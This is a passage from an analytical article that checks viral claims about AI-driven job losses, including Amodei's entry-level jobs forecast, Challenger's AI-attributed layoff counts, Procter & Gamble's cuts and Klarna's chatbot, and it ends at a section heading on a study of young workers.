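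Polls of this kind also give far higher numbers for AI's past effects. In *6 in 10 Companies Plan To Lay Off Employees in 2026*, a press release about a September 2025 poll, the résumé site Resume.org reported that 28% of companies had already replaced jobs with AI. A month earlier, the New York Fed had found that 1% of AI-using service companies had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months. Replacing a job doesn't always mean laying someone off, and the two surveys covered different groups of companies, but these differences can hardly explain the whole gap.

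ResumeTemplates.com published *6 in 10 companies plan to lay off employees in 2026* from what appears to be the same poll, with the same month, sample size and headline. Readers could easily mistake the two for separate surveys that agree. Through October 2026, employers had announced 44% fewer job cuts than in the same months of 2025. This is evidence against predictions of a worse year based on the poll, but it doesn't prove the poll wrong, because the poll didn't estimate how many people would be laid off.

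Sometimes the wording hides which people a percentage refers to. The website's July 2026 poll, *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off*, concluded that 13% "of all managers" had replaced a person's job with AI, but it surveyed only managers who already used AI at work and whose companies had more than 500 employees. Another résumé company, Resume Genius, surveyed 1,000 people who had been laid off in the previous two years for its *2026 AI Layoffs Report* (2026), and collected all the answers on a single day.

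Polls appeal to résumé companies partly because they are quick and inexpensive. A company can commission a poll and send a press release to news sites within weeks, and every article that mentions the result advertises the company to people worried about their jobs. The release for ResumeTemplates.com's January 2025 layoff poll, *Economic uncertainty, AI adoption, and cost-cutting measures drive expected workforce reductions*, advised workers to update their résumés. A sponsor can benefit from a frightening result without inventing anything, because it can choose the questions and put the most alarming answer in the headline.

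The polls can support the opposite story just as easily. Resume.org reported in a press release, *The Great Turnover*, that 59% of companies admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than money trouble. That number deserves no more trust than the 28%, though people who think AI layoffs are mostly an excuse like to quote it.

The World Economic Forum estimates that 92 million jobs in selected occupations will disappear by 2030 for all structural reasons. The estimate assumes that what large employers expected in 2024 will also apply to everyone else in those occupations. The Forum attributes about 9 million of these losses to AI, and it also expects AI to create 11 million jobs. The 92 million figure doesn't count jobs that AI has already taken, and the better surveys of companies have so far found only small effects on headcount.

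## "Half of all entry-level white-collar jobs"

The executives in these surveys were mostly forecasting for their own companies, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a forecast for the whole US economy. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

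### The interview

The famous sentence is a paraphrase by the reporters of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), including the loss of half the jobs, the 10% to 20% unemployment and the timeline of one to five years. The closest direct quotation describes a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs", which the reporters call one very possible scenario.

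The article contains no calculation, model or survey behind either number, and it doesn't define "entry-level" or "white-collar". Amodei argued from what he expected the technology to do. Anthropic's own research showed that people were then using AI mainly to help them do their jobs, and he expected companies to start having AI do the jobs itself, perhaps within a couple of years. Axios reports that he and others feared employers would then stop creating positions, next stop filling vacant ones, and finally replace existing staff. This is a reasonable account of how jobs could disappear, but it is as consistent with a loss of 10% as with a loss of 50%.

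Amodei is in a good position to judge how fast AI models are improving. He knows less about how quickly banks and law firms will reorganise, or how many new customers cheaper work will bring them, and a displacement forecast depends on both.

The reporters added evidence of their own, including recent cuts at Microsoft (6,000 jobs), Walmart (1,500) and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike (500). Of the three companies, they quote only CrowdStrike as mentioning AI.

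### Would it cause 10% to 20% unemployment?

If half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappeared, the effect on the unemployment rate would depend partly on how many of the displaced workers found other work. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so unemployment would rise from 4% to 10% if about 10 million more people became unemployed, and to 20% if about 27 million more did.

The table shows how far losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would go towards that if everyone affected kept looking for work but nobody found another job. A narrow count gives about 32 million white-collar jobs. A broad count of all managerial, professional, sales and office occupations, including nurses and teachers, gives roughly 100 million.

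| White-collar jobs | Share that are entry-level | Jobs lost | Resulting unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 million | A quarter | 4 million | 6.4% |
| 32 million | Half | 8 million | 8.7% |
| 100 million | A quarter | 12.5 million | 11.4% |
| 100 million | Half | 25 million | 18.7% |

The two parts of the forecast are consistent only on the broad count. On that count, for unemployment to reach 10%, about 80% of the people affected would have to stay unemployed if a quarter of the jobs are entry-level, or about 40% if half are. Even if none of them found work, the rate would not reach 20%. Unemployment could reach 20%, or 10% on the narrow count, only if AI also removed many senior or manual jobs or the job losses caused a general slump. Amodei may have meant this, but the article doesn't mention it.

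### Has Amodei changed his mind?

Amodei repeated the warning on *60 Minutes* in November 2025, and in January 2026 he published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In it, he calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that will take over less skilled work first and then move up. He feared it could leave a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people, which is a broader claim than the one about entry-level jobs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

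He sounded more hopeful in May 2026, on stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. Amodei was drawing on the *Jevons paradox*, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because using coal had become cheaper.

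The argument depends on how much more of a service people will buy when it gets cheaper. If AI did 90% of the work on each insurance claim, the company with 40 claims processors would need all of them only if it had ten times as many claims. That is unlikely, because the number of claims depends mostly on how many customers the company has and how often things go wrong for them. Demand for legal advice or custom software might grow more, since many people who could use them can't afford them now.

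Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption". The following month he argued that significant and lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

When a Bloomberg interviewer asked in 2026 whether the forecast still stood, Amodei said he was "still the same order of concern" but didn't give a new number, according to Telecomlive's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who keeps warning AI will wipe millions of*. In these statements, he neither withdrew the 50% figure nor explained how he arrived at it.

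Journalists made some of the changes. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* reports that Amodei called half of all white-collar jobs at risk. Unless most white-collar jobs are entry-level, leaving out "entry-level" at least doubles the number of jobs. The Miami Herald wrote "up to 50%", which turns his figure into the top of a range.

Critics attribute both Amodei's warning and his softening of it to self-interest. They say a frightening forecast advertises a powerful product, and a calmer one helps a company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was in 2026. Amodei answered people who call the warnings hype by asking what happens if they are right. Because critics can find a selfish motive for either position, his motives are a poor guide to whether the forecast is correct.

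### Other people's answers

Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, warned in 2025 that whole categories of jobs could vanish. In 2026, he said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". His admission is useful because it concerns a forecast whose date has arrived, although he also gave no numbers.

Dimon argued that economies are good at creating new work, and that they did so after farming became mechanised. He conceded that this doesn't help a town that loses its factory, and that US aid for workers displaced by the NAFTA trade agreement failed because it was too hard to get.

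Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, gave the most detailed answer. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* that McCrory found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market in July 2026. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. He did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later.

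McCrory also pointed out that no occupation in the O*NET database has all its tasks handled by Claude. That is weak reassurance, since an employer can cut staff without automating anyone's whole job. His unemployment comparison is stronger, but it can miss the entry-level job seekers Amodei's forecast is about, because the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never worked has no occupation in the data, and one who last worked in a café counts as a food-service worker, even if both are looking for jobs as analysts. McCrory noted that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the previous year. He also accepted that the outlook would change if AI began to automate innovation.

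### Scenarios that look like forecasts

A scenario describes what would follow from certain assumptions, which its author may think unlikely. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a scenario set in 2028 that readers took for a forecast.

The same could easily happen to figures from the Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers, reports that the Lab considered three ways AI could affect work: making people more productive in their existing roles, replacing some of their tasks, or creating new ones. If AI mainly replaced tasks, the Lab estimated that unemployment in 2032 could reach 21.2% in the information sector, 11.8% in financial activities and 10.7% in business services.

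The information sector, which includes publishing, telecoms and some software companies, employs fewer than 3 million people. If a fifth of them were out of work, they would account for less than half a percentage point of national unemployment. A headline that left out the sector could still read "21% unemployment by 2032", which would sound like support for Amodei.

### What the national figures can detect

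The first year of Amodei's window ended in May 2026. That November, unemployment was 4%, and new claims for unemployment benefits had fallen to 181,000 in the latest week, the lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *What to make of recent unemployment data* (2026). The Thanksgiving holiday probably lowered claims a little, but the US labour force was only about half its present size in 1969, so claims are now far lower as a share of workers.

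Employers also cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The payroll survey is too imprecise to distinguish a loss of 6,000 from no change, or even from a gain of 90,000, so the figure isn't evidence for or against AI job losses.

These figures rule out a wave of layoffs on the scale Amodei described. They reveal much less about the earlier steps in his account, in which employers stop creating jobs and filling vacancies. A graduate with no work history usually can't claim unemployment benefits, and one who settles for a job in a shop counts as employed.

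The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, instead tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. At the insurance company from earlier, for example, claims processors went from 40% of staff to about 35% in a year. If AI were replacing large numbers of workers, similar shifts should be happening unusually fast across the economy.

*If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the mix of jobs had changed since ChatGPT's release in 2022, but the pace of change had not increased enough to suggest a major shift. People whose last jobs were highly exposed to AI weren't staying unemployed longer either. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Lab, said she would expect large changes in both measures if AI were transforming the job market.

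The occupational mix is a good test of whether AI is eliminating whole occupations, but a poor test of whether it is eliminating entry-level jobs. If an accounting firm used to hire three experienced accountants and two trainees, and now hires five experienced accountants, it still has the same number of accountants. The Lab has also looked at age. According to the consultancy McKinsey, the Lab found no clear economy-wide effect of AI but considered the growing gap between younger and older graduates consistent with an effect on early careers. McKinsey also cites economists at the New York Fed who attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners.

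Payroll studies such as *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) find a relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations.

AI could also reduce pay without reducing the number of jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using data on what people do with Claude. They found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in the occupations where people used Claude most, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

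If they are right, unemployment data would miss most of the harm. But wage losses were largest among the lowest earners, and top earners had no significant loss, which you wouldn't expect if AI mainly threatened office careers. The payroll study also found the opposite adjustment, as employment fell while pay changed little. At least one of the two groups probably measured something other than AI's effect, or the effect differs a lot by age.

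### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The strongest figure on Amodei's side comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches careers and skills, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic trends had continued. They wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off", because employers never hired them.

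This is a counterfactual based on a trend line. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present. That trend would give about 33.4 million white-collar jobs now, compared with about 31.9 million in reality. Irwin and Brown don't explain which jobs count as white-collar, but 32 million is only about a fifth of US payroll jobs, so the definition must be fairly narrow.

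The gap is 4.5% of the expected total and has built up over roughly seven years, since 2019. It would disappear if expected white-collar job growth were about two-thirds of a percentage point a year lower than the 2005 to 2019 rate. Slower growth is plausible because baby boomers have been retiring. The size of the gap also depends on which years are used to calculate the trend. The period from 2005 to 2019 includes the recession of 2008 and 2009, and a trend line starting in 2010, when employment was low, would probably be steeper and make the gap larger.

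The same report gives a more convincing figure that doesn't depend on a trend line. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. That is a relative decline of 5% to 6%. A general shortage of workers doesn't easily explain it, since other employers grew.

The researchers caution that AI may not be the whole explanation, and also point to higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The end of the boom can explain why employment fell back towards the line, but not why it ended up 1.5 million below it, unless companies cut too far or the line was too high to begin with.

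The timing of the decline fits rising interest rates better than it fits AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, about a year before white-collar employment started to fall. By autumn 2023, after the decline had begun, only 3.7% of firms were using AI to produce goods and services. AI is therefore very unlikely to have started the decline, although it may have prolonged it as more companies adopted the technology.

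Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI's drag on payrolls gives some idea of how much of the gap could be due to AI. Goldman put the drag at 16,000 jobs a month, or about 190,000 over the year to spring 2026, an eighth of the 1.5 million. This isn't a direct test, because the estimate covers only one year and includes the whole economy.

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* also reports that in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. The share barely changed in the economy as a whole. That difference is what you would expect if AI were replacing junior staff, but the drop is modest. If 20% of postings were normally entry-level, an 8% fall would take the share to 18.4%. The average also includes the boom years, when companies were unusually willing to hire people without experience.

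Even if AI had caused the entire gap and every missing job were entry-level, the loss would be well under half. If a quarter of the expected 33.4 million jobs were entry-level, the 1.5 million missing jobs would be 18% of them. That would be a very serious loss for people leaving university, and most of it would not show up as layoffs.

### What to watch before May 2030

Amodei's prediction runs until May 2030. Unemployment would have to rise by six percentage points in about three and a half years to reach even the lower end of his range by then. That is possible, since it rose from 5% to 10% in less than two years around the 2008 financial crisis. But 10% unemployment wouldn't prove him right, because it has happened without AI.

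Economic output would help distinguish the future Amodei described from a recession. Unemployment rises in a recession, but output falls, whereas he described an economy that grows very fast while a fifth of people have no jobs. It would be good evidence for his forecast if unemployment rose while output and productivity grew strongly, with the worst job losses among beginners in office jobs exposed to AI. So would a sharp rise in how long these beginners stay unemployed.

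The other part of the forecast is harder to check because no official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs. The closest substitute is probably the number of people in their early twenties in office occupations. If there are still about as many entry-level white-collar jobs as in May 2025, they would have to decline by about 18% a year to halve by the forecast's deadline. A payroll study could detect a decline that steep within a year or so.

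If junior hiring recovers as interest rates fall, that would count against his prediction, because it would suggest that borrowing costs had been the main problem. Continued low unemployment would also count against it. If unemployment is still around 4% at the end of 2028, it would have to rise faster than it did after the financial crisis to reach 10% by the deadline.

A recession before then would make the evidence harder to interpret, as it would for Goldman's forecast. Gimbel thinks companies would have the strongest incentive to adopt AI on a large scale during a downturn, so it would help to see whether the jobs came back afterwards.

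Amodei's forecast could also turn out to be wrong because people acted on it. He told Axios that he was speaking out so that governments and companies would prepare. If they slowed the losses with retraining or taxes, low unemployment in 2030 wouldn't show that the danger had been imaginary. That makes the forecast hard to refute completely, especially since it concerned only what AI "could" do.

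The claim that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs is one chief executive's judgement, reported in May 2025, of what might happen by 2030. He gave no calculation to support it. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, below the 10% to 20% he warned of. White-collar employment has fallen since 2023 while other employment has grown, but the decline began before many companies used AI.

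## Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Each month Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm, adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. Employers blamed AI for 54,694 cuts from January to November 2025, according to its *Challenger Report* (2025). In the same months of 2026 they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of all those announced, according to *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) in the trade magazine Human Resources Director.

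Unlike an exposure score or a forecast, this figure is based on decisions that particular companies say they have made, but it depends on how they chose to describe those decisions.

### How the firm counts

Employers pay Challenger, an outplacement firm, to help the people they lay off find new work. Its monthly report draws on companies' announcements and mass-layoff data, according to CME Group, a futures exchange operator that publishes guides to economic statistics. The firm counts the job cuts and breaks them down by industry, state and reason. The reasons include restructuring, closures, tariffs, market and economic conditions, and, since 2023, AI.

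Announced job cuts can include vacant positions that the employer will close and hiring plans it has withdrawn, as well as layoffs (CME Group, 2025). The cuts may happen immediately, later or never.

Challenger seems to file each cut under a single reason. In November 2026 it put 25,107 cuts under market and economic conditions and 20,992 under AI, and Human Resources Director adds the two to get 61% of the month's total. That is correct only if no cut is counted under both reasons. But companies often give several reasons at once. If the insurance company had blamed both its new software and a bad year for premiums, Challenger would have had to pick one.

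The number of layoffs attributed to AI can depend heavily on how cuts are categorized. In July 2025 the firm reported 10,375 cuts under AI for the year so far and another 20,219 under "technological update", some of which were probably related to AI. Counting both categories as AI would have nearly tripled the AI total.

*Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) blurs the difference between the reason employers give for layoffs and the actual cause. It describes AI as "responsible for" 54,836 announced layoff plans that year, and in the next sentence as "cited". Journalists may then report planned cuts as jobs already lost. In the Newsweek article *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, Giella (2026) wrote that the 75,321 cuts employers announced for November were jobs "shed" that month.

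### A few very large months

| Month | Cuts blamed on AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 job cuts since 2023, and 42% of those came in October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026 alone. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) shows that October's 31,039 cuts made up nearly two-thirds of the AI total for the year to that point. In December, employers blamed AI for 142. These monthly changes mostly reflect when a few large companies announce layoffs, since the use of AI didn't fall by 99% in two months.

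The monthly figures vary so much that the choice of comparison month can produce very different headlines. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on the November data from the Chinese financial site 中财网, announces a 16-fold jump in AI layoffs. The figure is correct, but it is that large because October was the lowest month of the year. November's total was 46% lower than May's.

The annual comparison is more reliable, and AI-attributed cuts rose by 160%. AI's share of all cuts rose faster, from under 5% to 21%, because other cuts fell by half. Much of that fall had nothing to do with AI. The 2025 total included 293,753 cuts from the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, and government cuts were down 92% in 2026. If employers had announced as many cuts in total in 2026 as in 2025, AI's share would be 12%.

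The 160% rise in AI-attributed cuts doesn't by itself show that AI replaced more workers, because employers may have changed the reasons they give for layoffs. They blamed market and economic conditions for 245,086 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 and about 155,600 in the same months of 2026. Adding the AI cuts brings the totals to 299,780 for 2025 and about 298,000 for 2026, which are almost the same. You would expect this if employers had begun to blame AI for cuts they used to blame on the economy. You would also expect it if business conditions improved while AI replaced more people, and the match could be a coincidence.

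### Procter & Gamble's plan to 2030

One company can add substantially to a month's layoff total, as in November 2026. In *Challenger Report*, the firm's own account of that month, Blumenfeld (2026) ranks consumer products first among industries, with 16,807 cuts. She notes that Procter & Gamble, a consumer products company, planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

*Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), from the Austrian business magazine trend, gives the size of the workforce as 52,000 people in 35 countries, so the plan amounts to between 10,400 and 15,600 jobs.

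Challenger appears to have counted the top of Procter & Gamble's range, dated all of it to November 2026 and assigned all of it to Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, although many of the jobs must be in other countries. Challenger's total for Ohio rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 in November 2026. The later total is only 190 more than the top of the company's range.

If Challenger, Gray & Christmas also attributed Procter & Gamble's whole plan to AI, the company accounts for 74% of the month's AI-attributed cuts. This is an inference, but the other figures are consistent with it. Without Procter & Gamble's 15,600 cuts, consumer products companies announced only about 1,200, so Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, must have meant mainly Procter & Gamble when he said that consumer product makers were now citing AI.

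| November 2026 | As published | Without Procter & Gamble (15,600) |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts blamed on AI | 20,992 | 5,392 |
| AI's share of all cuts | 28% | 9% |
| All cuts, compared with November 2025 | up 6% | down 16% |
| All cuts, compared with October 2026 | up 71% | up 36% |

Cutting 15,600 jobs evenly through the end of 2030 would mean a little over 300 a month. Ordinary retirements and resignations could cover much of that without layoffs.

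It is also unclear how much P&G's plan to cut workers, including contractors, has to do with AI in the sense most readers would understand. Human Resources Director reports that the company named AI among its reasons. A Dow Jones story carried by Morningstar, *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), describes a long-running programme to digitise and automate the supply chain, which the company expects to help save $1.8 billion a year. Premium Beauty News' *Procter & Gamble to cut staff at its factories and distribution centers* adds that the company had complained a few weeks earlier about the cost of raw materials, logistics and energy. Factories were replacing packers with machines for reasons like these long before chatbots existed.

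The plan also largely explains why announced cuts jumped 71% in the November data even though new unemployment claims had fallen to their lowest level since 1969, a combination that 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) described as confusing. Procter & Gamble accounted for about half of that jump, and someone whose job may disappear in 2029 has no reason to claim benefits in 2026.

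Insurance layoffs are better evidence that employers outside technology have begun to blame AI. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record and slightly more than the 5,459 in November 2008. Allstate named AI as a factor in its cuts. But two companies are weak evidence of a trend, and technology companies have announced 178,450 cuts in 2026, more than any other industry.

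### Goldman's 208,000

Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists did their own count and found 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 15,000, or 8%, more than Challenger's total of 193,226 for the same period, which is its 214,218 minus November's 20,992. Challenger's count also starts in May 2023, when it recorded its first AI-attributed cuts.

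The two counts nearly agree for October 2026, at about 1,200 for Goldman and 1,265 for Challenger, so the gap must come from earlier months. Goldman may include announcements that gave AI as one of several reasons, which Challenger filed under another heading. It may also include companies or jobs outside the United States. Either could explain the gap, because one announcement the size of Procter & Gamble's would cover it.

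The small gap between the two figures doesn't make either more reliable, because both start from the same press releases. If a company misreports its reasons for layoffs, the mistake appears in both.

### Less than 1% of layoffs

The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI over eleven months average about 12,900 a month. That is equal to about 0.8%, or one in 130, of all layoffs and discharges, which ran at roughly 1.7 million a month in 2025 according to the official turnover survey. Layoffs may have fallen since then, as unemployment claims have, but they would have to fall to 1.3 million a month for the AI figure to reach 1%.

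Dividing by all separations, about 5 million a month, would give a quarter of 1%, but most of those are people quitting.

Even the better comparison is rough, because the 12,900 includes jobs that will be cut years from now and vacant positions, while the 1.7 million counts people who actually left.

The 21% is a share of announced job cuts, though it is often misread as a share of all layoffs. Employers announce about 63,000 cuts a month, equal to less than 4% of layoffs and discharges, and most layoffs happen at companies that issue no press release. If AI were behind 21% of those unannounced layoffs too, it would be causing more than 350,000 layoffs a month. If it were behind none of them, the true figure would be at most 12,900 a month. Challenger's data can't show where in that range the true figure falls, but the firm surveys described earlier suggest it is towards the low end, since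 few AI-using companies report layoffs because of AI.

However, the small percentage can understate the harm. A cook who loses a job when a restaurant closes can usually find similar work at another. If AI takes over a type of work, the people who did it may not find similar jobs, so a thousand such layoffs may do more lasting harm than a thousand ordinary ones. The cuts are also concentrated in a few industries, which a national average doesn't show.

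Elena Magrini, an economist at the data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labour data didn't show AI replacing workers en masse (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). She is right about mass replacement, but the data are little help in judging whether employers who blame layoffs on AI are telling the truth. The 112,713 cuts announced from January to July average about 16,000 a month, which is far too few to stand out in the national payroll survey.

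In July Andy Challenger said that AI was "shifting the labor market" but "not dismantling it", and pointed to a 25% rise in hiring over the year before (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report*, 2026). His firm's count of hiring plans is even less complete than its count of job cuts. Through November employers announced plans to hire 678,188 people, about 72% of them for seasonal jobs. That leaves roughly 190,000 planned non-seasonal hires in eleven months, while employers across the economy hire about 5 million people every month.

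### Blaming AI for other people's mistakes

A company that over-hired, lost customers or borrowed too much has a reason to blame its layoffs on AI. Investors may see replacing work with software as a sign of good management, but weak demand as a warning. Blaming AI for cuts made mainly for other reasons is called *AI washing*.

In a January 2026 research note, the consultancy Oxford Economics made the best-known case that some employers blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. It concluded that companies did not seem to be replacing workers with AI on any significant scale, and suspected that some were presenting layoffs as good news. It noted that employers in Challenger's data attributed only a small share of cuts to AI, and about four times as many to economic conditions. These AI-attributed cuts were also tiny beside the 1.5 million or more Americans who lose their jobs each month.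 It also argued that output per worker should have been growing faster if AI were replacing people at scale, which it generally wasn't.

These are good arguments against the claim of mass replacement, but they don't show that companies were lying. Replacing all 54,694 workers with software that did the same work would have raised output per worker in the United States by about 0.03%, too little for any productivity statistic to detect. The note may well be right about companies' motives, but its evidence is their incentive to mislead, not a count of companies caught doing so. Its data also end before the surge of 2026, when AI's share of announced cuts was more than four times as high.

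In late October 2025, Amazon announced about 14,000 office job cuts in a memo that described AI as transformative. Two days later, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that the cuts weren't really driven by AI, at least not yet, but by culture, meaning too many layers of management. If Challenger filed Amazon's cuts under AI, they made up 45% of its record AI total for that October. A later explanation on an earnings call wouldn't necessarily change a total that the press had already reported.

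AI can also lead to layoffs without doing any of the workers' tasks. Companies are spending more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026, by Goldman's estimate, and some are cutting staff to fund it. Andy Challenger said in April that, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". An employer who cuts 1,000 people to pay for data centres can honestly name AI as the reason. But this isn't displacement, because no software has taken over the tasks, and the company may have to hire again if the work still needs doing.

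### The box nobody ticked

In 2025 New York's labour department began asking employers whether AI or automation was a cause of the large layoffs they report to the state in WARN notices. Giella reports that no employer cited AI in the following year.

New York has about 6% of US jobs. If its employers had blamed job cuts on AI at the national rate, they would have accounted for about 3,300 of the 54,836 cuts that companies attributed to AI in 2025. Some of those cuts would have been too small or too gradual to require a notice, and others would have involved remote workers, whom the notices don't count. It's still hard to see why none would have been reported on the form as AI-related, unless employers are less willing to cite AI to a regulator than to investors.

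Giella points out that the zero could mean either that AI isn't driving the layoffs or that employers aren't reporting it. A company that has exaggerated AI's role has reason to be careful on an official form. A company that really has replaced people may fear bad publicity, lawsuits or a future tax on automation, and it can truthfully write "restructuring" instead. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, blames vague rules. He told Giella that until there is clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Connecticut and California have since passed their own disclosure requirements, which may produce better answers if they define the question more precisely.

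The zero makes the 54,836 figure less credible, because the same kind of employers gave a very different answer when they had to sign their answer, but it isn't evidence that AI caused no layoffs in New York.

### Jobs that go without an announcement

The count can also be far too low, because employers usually announce nothing when they stop hiring junior analysts, leave a vacancy open for good or let a team shrink as people resign. Goldman's tally also misses these losses, as Lichtenberg notes. Yet in the New York Fed's survey, service companies using AI more often reported hiring fewer people because of it than laying people off.

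Announcements also miss job losses at small firms. An accountancy practice with eight staff that replaces its bookkeeper with software won't issue a press release, and it is too small to file a WARN notice. A company that ends a contract with an outside supplier won't announce it either, and the supplier, whose staff lose the work, may not know why. Goldman's estimate of AI's net drag on payrolls, about 11,000 jobs a month in June, is meant to include some of these missing jobs. Its closeness to Challenger's 12,900 is a coincidence, because Goldman's figure is a modelled shortfall after allowing for some new jobs, while Challenger's is a sum of announcements.

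### Klarna's 700 agents

The Swedish payments company Klarna made perhaps the most quoted claim of this kind. In February 2024 it said that its new AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer-service chats. The company said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents, which many people took to mean that 700 people had lost their jobs.

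The figure of 700 is in full-time equivalents, so it measures an amount of work. It's also hard to reproduce. If 700 agents shared 2.3 million chats, each would handle about 3,300 a month, or one every three minutes of the working day, but Klarna said that customers had previously needed 11 minutes to settle a problem. Agents may have handled several chats at once, or the assistant may have taken mostly quick and easy ones. Klarna used about 3,000 agents at the time, so the assistant was taking two-thirds of the chats but less than a quarter of the work, which fits the second explanation.

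Most of these agents worked for outsourcing companies, not Klarna, and those companies could move them to other clients or let them go. Klarna had laid off about 700 of its own staff in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the similar number made the story easier to misread.

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the number of contracted customer service agents had fallen from about 3,000 to about 2,000. In May 2025 he told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, that quality had suffered, and that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Many news stories presented this as proof that replacing staff with AI had failed. But the recruitment began as a small pilot, and in November 2025 Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the recruitment began.

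Klarna's workforce fell from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900 in 2025, mostly because it didn't replace people who left. Some of the decline began with the 2022 layoffs, when investors were losing patience with companies like Klarna, and some may be due to AI. Klarna was also preparing to go public, which it did in September 2025, and it benefited from looking like a business that could grow without hiring.

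Klarna's record therefore supports a fairly strong claim about AI: a chatbot took over a large volume of simple customer service, and the company used about 1,000 fewer contracted agents. The record doesn't show how many of those agents became unemployed, and only Klarna can check the figures of 700 and 853. Challenger's count of US announcements probably includes none of this reduction, because the agents worked for other firms and the staff who left Klarna did so one at a time.

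US employers gave AI as a reason for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026. That total includes cuts that may take until 2030 or never happen, and about a tenth of it probably comes from a single plan. It equals less than 1% of layoffs and discharges. The figure shows that many more employers are now willing to blame AI than a year earlier, but not how many workers AI has displaced, which could be fewer or more.

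## "A 13% fall in jobs for young workers"

Of all the viral figures, this one has the strongest data behind it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study released in August 2025 by Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University, reported a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI since generative AI became widespread. Unlike Amodei's guess about what might happen to entry-level office jobs, this figure is based on company payroll records. Brynjolfsson told TIME that the study was the "largest scale, most real-time effort" so far to measure AI's effect on labour markets.

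"A 13% fall in jobs for young workers" leaves out the word "relative" and the restriction to occupations exposed to AI. Without them the claim is false, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the same records had barely changed.

### From payroll records to 13%

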